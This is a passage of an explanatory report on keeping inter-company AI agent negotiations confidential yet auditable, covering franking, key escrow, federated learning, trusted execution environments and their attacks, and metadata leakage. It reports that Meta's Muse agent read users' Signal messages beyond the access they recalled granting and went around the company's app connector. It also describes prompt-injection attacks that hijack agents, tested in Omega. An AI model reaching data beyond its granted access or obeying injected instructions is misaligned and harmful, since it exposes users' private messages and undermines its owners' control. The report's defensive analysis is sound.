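Sender binding prevents the supplier from sending an offer that the manufacturer would accept but be unable to report, and receiver binding prevents the manufacturer from reporting an offer that the supplier never sent. Facebook's first design did not provide sender binding, and *SoK* (2022), a survey of moderation methods for encrypted systems, describes an attack that made reports of abusive attachments fail. In some designs, reporting one message also exposed the rest of the session, which later researchers tried to fix.

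Only the hosting company has the tagging key, so only it can check the tag. An outside auditor has to trust the company's answer, and a company that colluded with the manufacturer could tag an offer the supplier never made. If the sales agent signs its offers, the auditor can check the signature without anyone's help. Franking is more useful for protocols such as AgentMesh, in which the agents don't sign their messages.

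Genuine messages can still mislead when others are left out. Suppose the supplier offers €41, the manufacturer replies that it will pay €43 for earlier delivery, and the supplier writes "Agreed". If the manufacturer reports only the supplier's two messages, the supplier seems to have agreed to €41.

Namavari and Ristenpart solve this by having the node count the messages that each side has sent and received. The node includes the current counts in a tag for every sending and every receipt:

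| Event | Sales agent: sent, received | Purchasing agent: sent, received |
|---|---|---|
| Sales agent sends the €41 offer | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Purchasing agent receives it | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Purchasing agent proposes €43 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Sales agent receives the proposal | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Sales agent writes "Agreed" | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |

The sales agent's counts of messages sent and received were 1 and 0 when it made the offer, and 2 and 1 when it agreed. An auditor can therefore tell that the manufacturer left out a message the agent received in between. If the agent had written "Agreed" before the €43 proposal arrived, the counts would have been 2 and 0.

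The node stores only four numbers for each conversation between two agents, or 100 for a group of 50. Because the tags also cover receipts, the manufacturer can report its own messages as well as the supplier's. If the hosting company is honest, the two companies can't fake the order of events even if they cooperate, though they can still decide to report nothing.

### Splitting a key among three parties

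Escrow is useful if a company has lost its records or refuses to open them. When the order is complete, the companies' software encrypts the order file with a new archive key, *K*, splits *K* into three shares, and then deletes *K*. The manufacturer, the supplier and the auditor each keep one share, and any two shares can rebuild *K*.

The usual method, Shamir's secret sharing, hides *K* in the equation of a straight line. The software treats *K* as a number, picks a random number *a*, and computes

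*f(x)* = *K* + *ax* mod *p*

Here *p* is a prime number larger than any possible key, and "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. The manufacturer gets *f(1)*, the supplier *f(2)* and the auditor *f(3)*. With the toy values *p* = 97, *K* = 41 and *a* = 30, the shares are 71, 4 and 34.

The manufacturer and the auditor can recover *K* by combining their shares. The shares differ by 2*a*, and 34 − 71 = −37, which equals 60 mod 97. So *a* is 30, and *K* is 71 − 30 = 41. The auditor's 34 alone does not reveal *K*, because for every possible *K* there is a line that passes through that share.

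| Who takes part | Can they open the archived file? | When they might need to |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer and supplier | Yes | They want to settle a warranty claim without the auditor |
| Manufacturer and auditor | Yes | The supplier refuses or has gone out of business |
| Supplier and auditor | Yes | The manufacturer refuses or has lost its records |
| Any one of them alone | No | |

Any two of the three parties can open the file, so one party can't block access by withholding its share, and the file is still recoverable if one party loses its share. The two companies may have kept readable copies of their own, so the scheme mainly restricts the auditor.

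The auditor can do nothing if both companies refuse, so this kind of escrow won't expose a fraud they committed together. The companies could give a fourth share to a regulator, which could then open the file with the auditor, but they could no longer keep outsiders out. The auditor should also check that its share is genuine. A company whose software made the shares could have given the auditor a random number instead, and the auditor might not find out for years. Some versions of the scheme let each holder check its share on receipt.

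### The objection to escrow

*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known case against escrow. In it, 15 computer scientists and security experts respond to American and British officials who wanted guaranteed access to encrypted communications. The US government had tried something similar in the 1990s with the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a government master key, and eventually gave up.

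They worry mainly that stored keys create a new target. Anyone who steals an escrow key can read whatever it decrypts, including old data that would have been safe if the software had deleted its keys. They point to the Vodafone Greece affair, in which unknown intruders used a telephone switch's built-in wiretapping function to listen to 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. With authenticated encryption, anyone with the key can also forge messages. Governments would also have to agree on who keeps the keys, which is hard when the data crosses borders.

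Much of this applies to access that has to be fast, secret and universal. Abelson and colleagues say that engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but the police want access too quickly for either. An auditor looking into a finished order can wait a week for a company to fetch its share of the key. Abelson and colleagues also note that many corporations already escrow the keys to their devices, but warn that a company's system is hard to extend to the whole world.

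The scheme for the housings is much smaller. Both companies agree to it, and each order has its own key. A thief who broke into the auditor's system would get thousands of key shares, but only one per order, and one share can't decrypt anything by itself. Forgery isn't much of a threat if the file contains signed offers, because the archive key doesn't let anyone sign as the supplier.

The other objections still apply. If two parties can open the file in seven years, so can a thief who steals two shares. A court with authority over the auditor and one of the companies could order both to use their shares. These risks may be acceptable for the sealed record of a finished deal. They are much harder to justify for live messages, because the agents would have to keep keys that they now delete after a single use.

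| Way of giving access | Who can read | Who knows about it | What one stolen key exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable log | The company that keeps it and anyone it chooses to show | Possibly only that company | With the log's key, every conversation in the log |
| Auditor in the group | Every member, including the auditor from the time it joins | Every member's software | With the auditor's current keys to one group, new messages there until the keys change |
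| Message franking | The two agents, and whoever receives the revealed message | The company that reveals it and whoever checks it | With one message's key, that message; with the node's tagging key, nothing, but the thief can fake reports |
| Two-of-three escrow | Any two holders together | All three know the scheme exists, but two can open the file without telling the third | With one share, nothing; with the rebuilt key, the whole file for that order |

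### Learning from other companies' agents

These methods all give an auditor access to particular conversations or files. Patterns such as the foundries' rising prices show up only in the combined records of many companies, and some companies might not want to share theirs. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Architecture for Multi-Tenant Agent Systems* (Kale, 2026) proposes a way for companies to learn from one another's agents while keeping their records in-house. Kale works at Cisco, and the document is an individual's draft, like Chapman's.

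The proposal uses federated learning, in which each company trains a shared model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model. For instance, 250 manufacturers might train a model to recognise malicious instructions in suppliers' messages:

1. A coordinator chooses some of the companies and sends them the current model.
2. Each company trains the model on its own agents' traces, such as their prompts, tool calls and results. If the resulting change to the model is larger than an agreed limit, the company scales it down.
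3. The company adds random noise and submits the change in a masked form, so that the service that combines the changes learns only their total.
4. A program called the privacy accountant records how much the training may have revealed so far. Training stops when the total reaches an agreed budget.

A simple way to mask the changes is for each pair of companies to agree on a random number that one company adds to its changes and the other subtracts from its own. The random numbers cancel out in the total.

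The budget comes from differential privacy. Let *M* be the whole training process, *D* the companies' combined records, and *D′* the same records without one company's. For every set *S* of possible results, the process must satisfy

Pr[*M(D)* ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M(D′)* ∈ *S*] + δ

If ε and δ are small, every result is nearly as likely without the company's records as with them, so the finished model can't reveal much about that company. Kale works through an example with 250 companies, 25 of them in each of 100 rounds, and δ set to one in a million. The noise is a multiple of the limit on each company's change:

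| Noise | ε after 100 rounds | *e*^ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | About 7.5 | About 1,800 |
| 1.5 | About 4.4 | About 81 |
| 2.0 | About 2.9 | About 18 |

The example's budget is 3, so only the highest noise level is acceptable. Even then, in the worst case, some results could be 18 times as likely with a company's records as without them, which is a fairly loose guarantee for a company with valuable secrets. More noise would tighten the guarantee but make the model less accurate.

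A dishonest coordinator could also single out one company by filling the rest of a round with 24 participants it controls, then subtracting their changes from the total to recover that company's change. Kale suggests choosing the participants with a random seed fixed in advance. The noise the targeted company adds to its own change also gives it some protection.

The drawback for an auditor is that a model trained this way can warn every manufacturer about a common trick without identifying who used it. If only one company has encountered the trick, the noise may hide it completely. The manufacturers need something simpler than a model to check the foundries' prices. Kale refers to the Distributed Aggregation Protocol, a draft internet standard for combining measurements without revealing each one. With it, the 40 manufacturers could calculate the average price they paid each month. They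 would see it rise from €41 to €46, and could then decide whether to show their quotes to a competition authority.

Masking the changes also makes sabotage harder to catch. A company could submit changes that teach the model to overlook malicious messages from that company. The usual defence is to inspect each company's changes, but masking hides them. Kale concludes that no single mechanism can fully provide both privacy and inspection. Companies can keep the changes private and test only the combined result, or let a trusted party examine each change. They can also compromise by requiring a cryptographic proof that each change is within the agreed limit, or by inspecting the changes inside a trusted execution environment.

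## The case for protecting the machine on which the agent runs

The purchasing agent has to decrypt an offer before it can compare it with its €45 ceiling, and anyone who controls the agent's machine can then read the offer too. This is no problem if the manufacturer runs the agent on its own computers. If it rents a machine from a cloud company, that company can copy whatever is in the agent's memory, including the order file and the keys that open it, no matter how little the relay and the storage node can read. Methods for calculating on encrypted data exist, but Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes them as expensive and specialised.

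The model provider can also read the agent's prompts. According to an Ars Technica article republished by SoylentNews, the court order requiring OpenAI to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations also covered chats logged through its API, which other companies' software uses. The article adds that people may read some conversations with Google's Gemini.

Supporters of trusted execution environments (TEEs) want to close both gaps with hardware. The agent would still work on plaintext, but only inside a sealed part of the machine that the cloud company can't look into.

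### How Muse read Signal messages

Encryption does little to protect a message once it has arrived. For example, a Meta employee reported that Muse, a personal AI agent the company launched in September 2026, had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal. She did not recall giving Muse access to other apps.

Reuters asked staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group, to help reproduce this. In its November 2026 report, carried by The Straits Times as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, the testers told Muse to read Signal messages. On an Android phone, Muse took the text from notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with Apple's tools for people with disabilities. In both cases it used permissions granted during setup and bypassed Meta's tool for connecting apps. The attempt failed on an iPhone.

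Meta called the employees' complaints "isolated incidents" and said Muse can enter other apps only with permissions that users explicitly grant. It also said that many of the messages employees had flagged were hallucinations, or text the model had made up, and that it had already dealt with them. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA* (2026) reports Meta's later reply that employees use different versions of Muse than the public does. Hallucination could explain some of the other complaints, such as bank balances that an employee didn't recognise, and Reuters could not establish whether those were real. It doesn't explain the Signal messages, because testers reproduced the access. However, the testers asked Muse to read the messages, so the evidence that it did so unprompted comes only from employees' posts.

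Muse's security design did not help here. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a software-defined computer in Meta's cloud, and a second agent called Sentinel must approve everything Muse sends to the internet. This design keeps one user's agent from reaching another user's data, but the Signal messages came from the user's own phone.

On 20 November Signal began blocking AI assistants from reading its screen. On iPhones with iOS 27 it prevents screenshots, and on Android it does so once it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. Both settings are on by default. Shivam, in *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy*, notes that an agent might still get messages from stored files, and that Signal can't offer reliable protection on Macs. Blocking screenshots also doesn't stop an agent from reading notifications,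 which is how Muse got the messages on Android. Apple announced tighter permissions for Macs in the same week, but permissions that users have already granted stay in force.

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, had predicted this kind of problem at Davos in January. According to Bloomberg (2026), she argued that an agent needs data from many apps to be useful, and gathers it in its context window, the text its model is working on. Anyone who hijacks the agent can then read that text without breaking any encryption. She described this as breaking the "blood-brain barrier" between an app and the operating system. The November tests support her point about access, but they did not test hijacking.

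Changing one's own settings isn't enough either. CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* points out that a recipient's agent can read a message without the sender knowing. If the supplier's sales manager follows the negotiation on a laptop with an assistant like Muse, the assistant may send the manufacturer's messages to a company that neither side chose to handle them.

### How a sealed machine gets its keys

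A trusted execution environment (TEE) is useful for an agent on a rented server, where the danger comes from the server's owner. It can't protect the sales manager's laptop from an assistant she has given access. Normally the hypervisor, the cloud company's software for running virtual machines, can read everything in their memory. AMD's TEE, SEV-SNP, blocks this access for a whole virtual machine.

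Suppose the manufacturer rents such a machine for its purchasing agent and keeps the agent's private keys on a small server in its own office. The agent would get its keys like this:

1. The cloud company starts the virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory and keeps a table of which parts belong to it, so that the hypervisor can't read or alter them.
2. A security processor inside the chip hashes the software in the virtual machine before it runs. This hash is called a measurement.
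3. The manufacturer's key server sends a fresh random number. The virtual machine creates a Diffie–Hellman key pair, and the security processor signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and a hash of the public key. Producing such a report is called attestation.
4. The key server checks that the signature leads back to AMD, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the measurement matches the version of the software that the manufacturer approved.
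5. The two sides complete the Diffie–Hellman exchange, and the key server sends the agent's private keys under the resulting shared key.

If the cloud company adds a line to the software that copies every offer to a file, the measurement changes and the key server sends nothing. The company can't reuse yesterday's report either, because that report contains yesterday's random number.

The manufacturer still has to trust AMD and whoever physically hosts the server. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, lists what must be trusted: AMD's manufacturing, its management of the root keys, the firmware of its security processor, and the host not to tamper with the hardware. The host is usually the cloud company that also runs the hypervisor. The manufacturer therefore assumes that this company might read its data through software but would not tamper with the hardware to do so.

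WhatsApp already uses this method for AI features such as message summaries. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains that the user's phone encrypts each request so that only the phone and the selected TEEs can decrypt it, and that the TEEs do not store the messages.

### Omega, a sealed platform for agents

Summarising a chat takes one request, but a purchasing agent works for days, remembers earlier offers and contacts other companies. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a platform for agents of this kind. Omega runs many agents inside one sealed virtual machine and is designed to keep them apart with three privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level and measures everything that loads after it. The software that manages the agents runs at the middle level, and the agents and their language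 model run at the lowest.

The model also runs inside the seal, on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor that protects its own memory, so the negotiation never reaches an outside model provider. This works with a model that Omega can load, such as the version of Llama in the tests. If the purchasing agent instead called a provider's model over the internet, the provider would read the agent's prompts unless the provider ran its own sealed service.

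Agents in Omega have no direct access to the network. When an agent wants to use a tool or contact another agent, the managing software checks the request against a policy that the agent can't see or change. The policy can restrict which agents it contacts, which functions it calls, how often it calls them, and what values it passes to them. For example, the manufacturer could let its agent accept one offer from the approved foundry, at no more than €45 apiece, after the procurement manager confirms. Unlike AgentMesh's policy engine, Omega's can enforce the price limit, if the price is in a separate field. It would be much harder to catch an agent hinting at that limit in the text of a message.

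Omega also records each agent's launch, tasks, model requests, outside calls and policy decisions in a tamper-evident log. It returns the relevant part of the log with each result, and the attestation shows that a genuine copy of Omega produced it. The agent's long-term memory is encrypted on the cloud company's disks. Each entry has a number from a counter that only goes up, so the company can't pass off an old copy of the memory as the current one.

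The researchers measured what this costs:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Checking the platform | 8.3 seconds |
| Checking the language model | 15.6 seconds |
| Checking the agent's software | 1.6 seconds |
| Checking one task's input and result | About 0.2 seconds |
| Checking one tool request against the policy | About 0.04 seconds |

Omega can reuse the first three results, so the manufacturer waits about 25 seconds once and then a fraction of a second per task. Excluding the time for measurement, each turn of an agent's work took on average 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter way of separating programs. These delays matter little in a negotiation that lasts days.

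The team then tested the policies with malicious instructions, such as one telling an agent to buy two guitars when the user had asked for one. The attacks succeeded about 98% of the time without a policy and never with one. But the researchers wrote each policy to stop a specific attack, so the test is better evidence that the policies can be enforced than that a company would think of the right rules in advance. For one of the five attack types, the policy only asked the user to confirm the action, which works if the user notices that the amount is wrong. The best model made the correct tool call in only 81% of the attacked tasks with the policy on, compared with 99% without an attack.

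The prototype ran without the three privilege levels or the measured start-up. The researchers estimate that the privilege levels would add almost no delay, but they haven't shown the complete design working. They also exclude physical attacks and side channels (leaks through timing or memory patterns, for example).

### What attestation tells an overseer

An auditor who receives a valid report from the purchasing agent's machine learns which software the machine loaded. *AMD SEV-SNP* states that a valid report doesn't mean the software is correct. Each of the three foundries could prove that it was running an approved pricing agent with an unmodified model, even while the price of housings rose from €41 to €46. A malicious message in the agent's inbox also wouldn't change the measurement of its software.

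The measurement is also just a hash, so it is useful to the auditor only if somebody has examined the source code and can show that it produces software with that hash. If the supplier rents its sealed sales agent from a broker that keeps the code secret, attestation proves that the broker's program is running but not what the program does with the supplier's price floor. Confer, an AI assistant from Signal's creator Moxie Marlinspike, avoids this problem by running on open-source software that users can check.

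*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, warns that every input left out of the measurement can become a vulnerability. For instance, if the purchasing agent read its price ceiling from an unmeasured settings file on the cloud company's disk, the cloud company could change €45 to €60 and the report would look the same. Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system before launch and found several flaws that undermined its privacy, all of which Meta fixed.

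The report may also come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with a TLS connection. In a relay attack, the customer checks a report from a genuine server but encrypts data for a malicious one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. WhatsApp's system was among those affected.

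Within these limits, attestation can help an auditor check a company's promise to log every offer, which is otherwise hard to verify from outside. If the logging is part of the measured software, the auditor can verify before the negotiation starts that the agent can't run without it.

### Objections to sealed servers

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, does not accept that TEEs make AI compatible with private messaging. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) starts from the expectation that only the participants can read an encrypted conversation. Encryption keeps out the company that runs the service, but nothing guarantees what happens after a message reaches a phone, and AI features further blur the boundary of the private conversation. Portnoy and Klosowski are less concerned about features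 that run entirely on the device than about those that need a company's servers, for which the industry offers TEEs as the solution.

EFF also wants AI built into a device not to access encrypted conversations unless the user opts in, and to be easy to turn off. Those demands apply to the Muse case because, according to one of the Meta employees, the permission that exposed Signal messages on Android was on by default.

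Another critic, dkg, in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, considers the hardware's protection unreliable, especially against an operator as powerful as Meta. He recommends running the AI on the user's own equipment.

The two companies' purpose is to have an AI read the messages, so the concern about uninvited readers matters less to them, but where the agent runs matters just as much. A manufacturer that can run the model on its own servers can keep out the cloud company and the model provider without relying on a TEE. The supplier may be too small to do this, in which case it would have to choose between a rented machine with a TEE and one without.

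### Attacks since October 2025

The seal's value depends on what an attacker needs to break it. Researchers have published at least six attacks since 2025. Some require a few minutes of physical access to the server, and others require only software.

TEE.fail and Battering RAM both use an interposer, a small device that fits between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the same weakness. The processor encrypts memory so that the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext. If one block of the purchasing agent's memory always contained either "accept" or "reject", someone watching the memory would see only two ciphertexts and could tell each time the decision changed.

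TEE.fail exploits such repetition to recover secrets. According to The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025), these sometimes included the keys that fully updated machines use to sign attestation reports. A thief with such a key can sign a report for software running on an ordinary computer. The manufacturer's key server would then send the agent's keys to an unprotected machine, even though nobody had tampered with the server the manufacturer thought it was renting.

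De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) attack the memory differently in *DDRop*. They built an interposer that discards selected writes, so the processor later reads old data that still decrypts correctly. If the purchasing agent lowered its ceiling from €45 to €42 and the device dropped that write, the agent would go on using €45. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used dropped writes to take control of the tables that map a virtual machine's memory. With TDX's default settings, each attempt had a 50% chance of switching the victim into debug mode, which let the hypervisor read its memory. They then restored the original data, and the victim's attestation status never changed. They could also make their own machine, running any software, produce a valid attestation report for someone else's approved software.

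The other three attacks need no physical access, but they need control of the host's software, which a TEE should withstand. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains how a cloud company could alter the start-up firmware so that the table protecting each virtual machine's memory is never set up, while the chip reports no problem. *Mior* (2026) achieves much the same by diverting the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls. *SKYFALL* recovers data that a sealed machine has left in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data.

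| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 | Took keys from Intel and AMD machines, in some cases including those that sign reports |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Physical access to install an interposer | Extracted secrets by making several addresses lead to the same memory |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Control of an AMD server's firmware and hypervisor | Read and changed sealed memory; forged reports |
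| DDRop, September 2026 | A brief visit to the server, control of its software and $159 of parts | Read sealed memory and forged reports on Intel; more limited effects on AMD |
| Mior, September 2026 | Control of an AMD server's software | Read and changed sealed memory; forged reports |
| SKYFALL, 2026 | Privileged software on an AMD server | Read data from sealed machines |

### What the manufacturers and researchers propose

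Intel and AMD treat the physical attacks as outside what their products are meant to resist. SC Media reports that neither company plans a fix for TEE.fail. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports the same position on physical access for DDRop, which no simple software patch can stop. AMD did release firmware updates against Fabricked for several generations of its server processors, so a manufacturer renting a sealed AMD machine should have its key server reject reports from machines with older firmware.

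*TEE Anchor* argues that physical attacks are harder in a well-guarded data centre than where anyone can reach the machines. It proposes that an organisation vouch for its own servers in addition to the chip's report. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to assure customers which data centre their virtual machine is in. Either would help against someone using a stolen signing key on a computer outside the data centre, but both require customers to trust the company that runs the building again.

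De Meulemeester and colleagues list several ways to get around the protections: through a technician with access to the racks, a memory module altered in transit, or a government that compels the operator to give it access. The last is a problem for anyone who adopted protected machines so that a court could get nothing from the cloud company.

The seal therefore protects well against a curious administrator or an outside hacker who gets into the cloud company's systems, provided the firmware is up to date. It protects much less against a cloud company that is determined to read one customer's data and can send someone to the rack. Hardly anyone would go to that trouble to learn the price of 10,000 steel housings, but a node serving a whole industry would be a more tempting target.

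### When only the agent has the keys

In most designs of this kind, a person still has a key. Confer stores conversations under a key that stays on the user's device. Meta has announced a similar mode for Muse, called Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt the agent's entire virtual machine with a key that only the user holds. AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant* reports that Meta recruited Marlinspike to design it. He also opposes AI companies' surveillance of users, according to *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026).

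The mode was not ready when Muse launched in September 2026. Android Authority's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026) reported that it would arrive later that year, and AI Central found no timetable for publishing the design or for the independent audits that Meta had promised. In the launch version, company policy rather than encryption limits what Meta's staff can see.

A company could go further by having the agent create its keys inside the TEE and never release them. No employee could then leak the negotiation or give a thief the keys by mistake. The supplier might even reveal its real costs to the manufacturer's agent, if it could verify that the agent would use them only to find a fair price and that no manager would see them.

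This protection would create risks for the manufacturer. When it fixed a bug in the agent, the new version would have a different measurement, so the old version would have to hand over the keys under a rule that somebody wrote in advance. The manufacturer would lose the order file if that rule was too strict or if the only sealed machine with the keys broke down. If the rule was too loose, anyone who could get an update approved could read everything.

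An auditor could not get readable records from anyone, because even a manufacturer willing to share its records would have only ciphertext. If a malicious message had taken over the agent in March, the manufacturer might see only the results, such as an order at an odd price, and have no way to find out why. It could stop the agent by no longer paying for the machine, but that might destroy the only means of reading what the agent had done.

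The attacks on TEEs make this worse. A cloud company that installed a DDRop device on an Intel server could read a negotiation that the manufacturer couldn't, and the manufacturer would have no readable copy to help it work out what had been taken.

The agent's software could avoid most of this by encrypting each log entry for an outside auditor, or under an escrow scheme like the one for finished orders. Both companies could use attestation to check that it does this before they send the first offer. Omega takes the simpler approach of giving the user the log along with the result. Either way, a human can read the record again, and the companies have to decide who can read it before the agent starts work, because they may not be able to change this afterwards.

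## What an operator can still learn without reading the content

Even if both agents ran in sealed machines and encrypted every log entry for an auditor, the hosting company would still deliver their messages, so it would see each message's address, arrival time and length. Supporters of encryption and supporters of outside oversight disagree about how much this metadata matters. If it reveals a lot, encryption protects the pump manufacturer less than the manufacturer expects, but the hosting company can also oversee the agents better than critics of encryption fear.

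### What the relay can record

Microsoft says the AgentMesh relay has access to each message's sender and recipient names, identifier, time and ciphertext. Microsoft acknowledges that this exposes who talks to whom, when, and how large each message is. Agents also send the relay a signal every 30 seconds to show that they are running, and the relay marks an agent as offline after 90 seconds of silence.

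The registry that hands out agents' public keys also stores what each agent can do, what software it runs on and when it was last seen. Its operator can see which agent requested whose keys, and a request usually means that a conversation is about to start.

A rival may also be able to use the registry to estimate how many conversations other agents open with the supplier. Each one-time key has a number, and the keys in Microsoft's example are numbered in order. If the supplier's agent also numbered its keys in order, a rival could fetch one on 1 March and another on 1 April and subtract the numbers. A difference of 240 would suggest about 240 conversations that month. Numbering the keys at random would prevent this.

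In Chapman's protocol, the operator of the message service can see the endpoints, sizes and times of messages. The operator can see more in group conversations. The message that adds a new member names the agent that sent the invitation and includes the group's key tree, whose leaves contain the members' names. Later additions and removals are sent as public commits, which are signed but not encrypted. If 50 agents were working on an order, the hosting company could list them and see when the manufacturer dropped a foundry.

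A few days of such records can reveal the outcome of a deal. Suppose the purchasing agent sends messages of similar length to three foundries on Monday. By Wednesday it is exchanging messages with only one of them, and on Thursday the agent and that foundry both contact the same carrier. The hosting company can guess who won the order, but not the price.

### The request that names the task

The relay can read the knock that opens an AgentMesh conversation. Besides describing the task as "Process customer refund #12345", Microsoft's sample knock lists the permissions required (write access to payments and read access to customer records) and sets a minimum trust score of 700.

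The relay can also read the reply. An acceptance includes conditions, such as a time limit, and a refusal contains a reason, such as insufficient trust. The relay's operator therefore learns about the refund, the systems it involves and whether the other company was willing to handle it.

The knock is the most useful thing on the node for an operator that wants to oversee agents. The operator could hold every request for payment permissions until a person had approved it. The sending agent signs its stated intent, so the agent's owner would find it hard to deny that intent later. But the operator has to trust the description, as it does with the readable forms attached to handoffs, and an agent that planned to copy customer records could call the job a refund.

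Microsoft puts the knock before the key exchange so that agents can reject unwanted requests early, which helps when they are flooded with requests. The sender could hide the task and keep most of that benefit by encrypting the task description with the recipient's long-lived public key, which the registry already has. The recipient would have to decrypt each request before judging it, but this takes very little computation.

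Chapman puts the declared purpose inside the encrypted message, so the hosting company can read it only if an agent sends the object unencrypted.

### Patterns in stored data

A storage node can see which encrypted records an agent fetches. *Peekaboo, I See Your Queries* (Nie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of leak from encrypted databases. The access pattern is which encrypted files the server returns, the volume pattern is how many it returns, and the search pattern is whether two searches are for the same word. FOKS has a similar leak, because the same file name always produces the same HMAC. If the hosting company worked out which record held the penalties for late delivery, and then saw both companies' agents start opening it every day, it could guess that the housings were late.

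In *More Than You Expect!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) attack encrypted databases that search by meaning. Such a database represents each record as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and returns the records whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The client encrypts the records, embeddings and queries, so the server sees only the identifiers of the records it returns.

The attack, called SAGE, relies on the fact that records about the same subject tend to come back together. For each pair of records, it divides the number of searches that returned both by the number that returned at least one. In the researchers' example, five searches of a medical database return these records:

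| Search | Records returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 |

Records 5 and 6 always appear together, so they score 1. Records 1 and 2 score 2/3, while records 4 and 5 score only 1/4. The scores separate the records into two groups, 1 to 4 and 5 to 7. They don't reveal what either group is about, but an operator who learns that record 2 concerns cardiology can guess that records 1, 3 and 4 do too.

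In the main test, the server observed 2,000 searches, each of which returned 100 records, and had category labels for 1% of the records. SAGE then assigned the right category to 84.3% of the observed records in the easiest of four datasets and 27.8% in the hardest. The datasets had between 4 and 100 categories.

A second version of the attack needs no known records, only an estimate of how common each category is. It correctly identified the category of 66.9% of the records in a collection of news articles in four categories. The researchers had made one category about 48% of the collection, so always guessing that category would already have been right almost half the time.

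Giving the records meaningless identifiers doesn't stop SAGE if each record keeps the same one, because the server only has to recognise a record when it appears again. Nie and colleagues' attack on keyword searches uses only occasional periods of observation. It identified about 90% of the searches, and more than 40% when the client padded its files to disguise their size. The attacker needs similar documents for comparison, which a company that hosts other manufacturers' unencrypted orders might well have.

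### Hiding which record an agent reads

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) is a way of storing data so that the server can't tell which record a client wants. The crudest method is to download every record each time, which for a database of a million records means a million downloads to read one. Path ORAM, a well-known design, needs far fewer because it keeps moving the records:

1. The server stores the encrypted records in a tree, and the agent keeps a private list of the branch on which each record lies.
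2. To read a record, the agent downloads everything on that branch, from the root to the leaf.
3. The agent assigns the record to a new, randomly chosen branch, re-encrypts everything it downloaded and writes it back.

The server sees the agent read a random branch each time, even if the agent needs the same record twice. With a million records, the tree might have 20 levels with room for four records at each node. The agent would then download 80 records and upload 80 to read one.

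No design can avoid this kind of overhead entirely. *Stronger Lower Bounds for Online ORAM* (2019) recounts Larsen and Nielsen's 2018 proof that if an ORAM with *n* records has to handle requests one at a time as they arrive, its overhead must grow at least in proportion to log *n*. The overhead is the amount of data transferred divided by the amount the client wanted. *Lower Bounds for Oblivious Data Structures* (2018) adds that the proof holds however the data is encoded, and even against attackers with realistic limits on their computing time. Going from a thousand records to a million roughly doubles the minimum overhead, because log *n* doubles.

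For a single order file, the two companies don't need ORAM, because they can download the whole file every time. The overhead of hiding which records the agents read matters more for a database of every order a manufacturer has placed in ten years. Even with ORAM, the hosting company sees when and how often the agents read the database.

### Traffic between an agent and its model

Traffic analysis means inferring something about encrypted messages from their size and timing. In an example from *Conformal Prediction for Offensive Security* (2026), someone who sends bursts of messages late at night reveals their sleeping hours and perhaps their closest friends.

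Language models are unusually exposed because many services send each token, which is a word or part of a word, as soon as the model produces it. Encryption adds a fixed number of bytes to each token, so the manufacturer's internet provider could see a series of sizes that follows the lengths of the words in the reply.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether packet sizes and timing reveal the topic of a conversation. They sent 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal to each of 28 models, 100 times per version, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained software to recognise the topic from the packet sizes and timing, and tested it on wordings it had not seen. For 13 of the 28 models, the software scored at least 98% on a measure that combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall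 (the share of target conversations it finds).

A spy would face far more unrelated conversations than this, so McDonald and Bar Or projected the results to a network where only one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering. For 17 models, the software would find a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. If it were set to find half of them, it would still raise no false alarms for eight models, but for GPT-4.1 mini about nine alarms in ten would be wrong.

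McDonald and Bar Or rightly advise caution about the projection. For most models, the test used fewer than 12,000 unrelated conversations, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 4,000. At that rate, software monitoring 10,000 unrelated conversations and one target conversation would raise 2.5 false alarms on average. If it detected a fifth of target conversations, it would average only 0.2 correct alarms.

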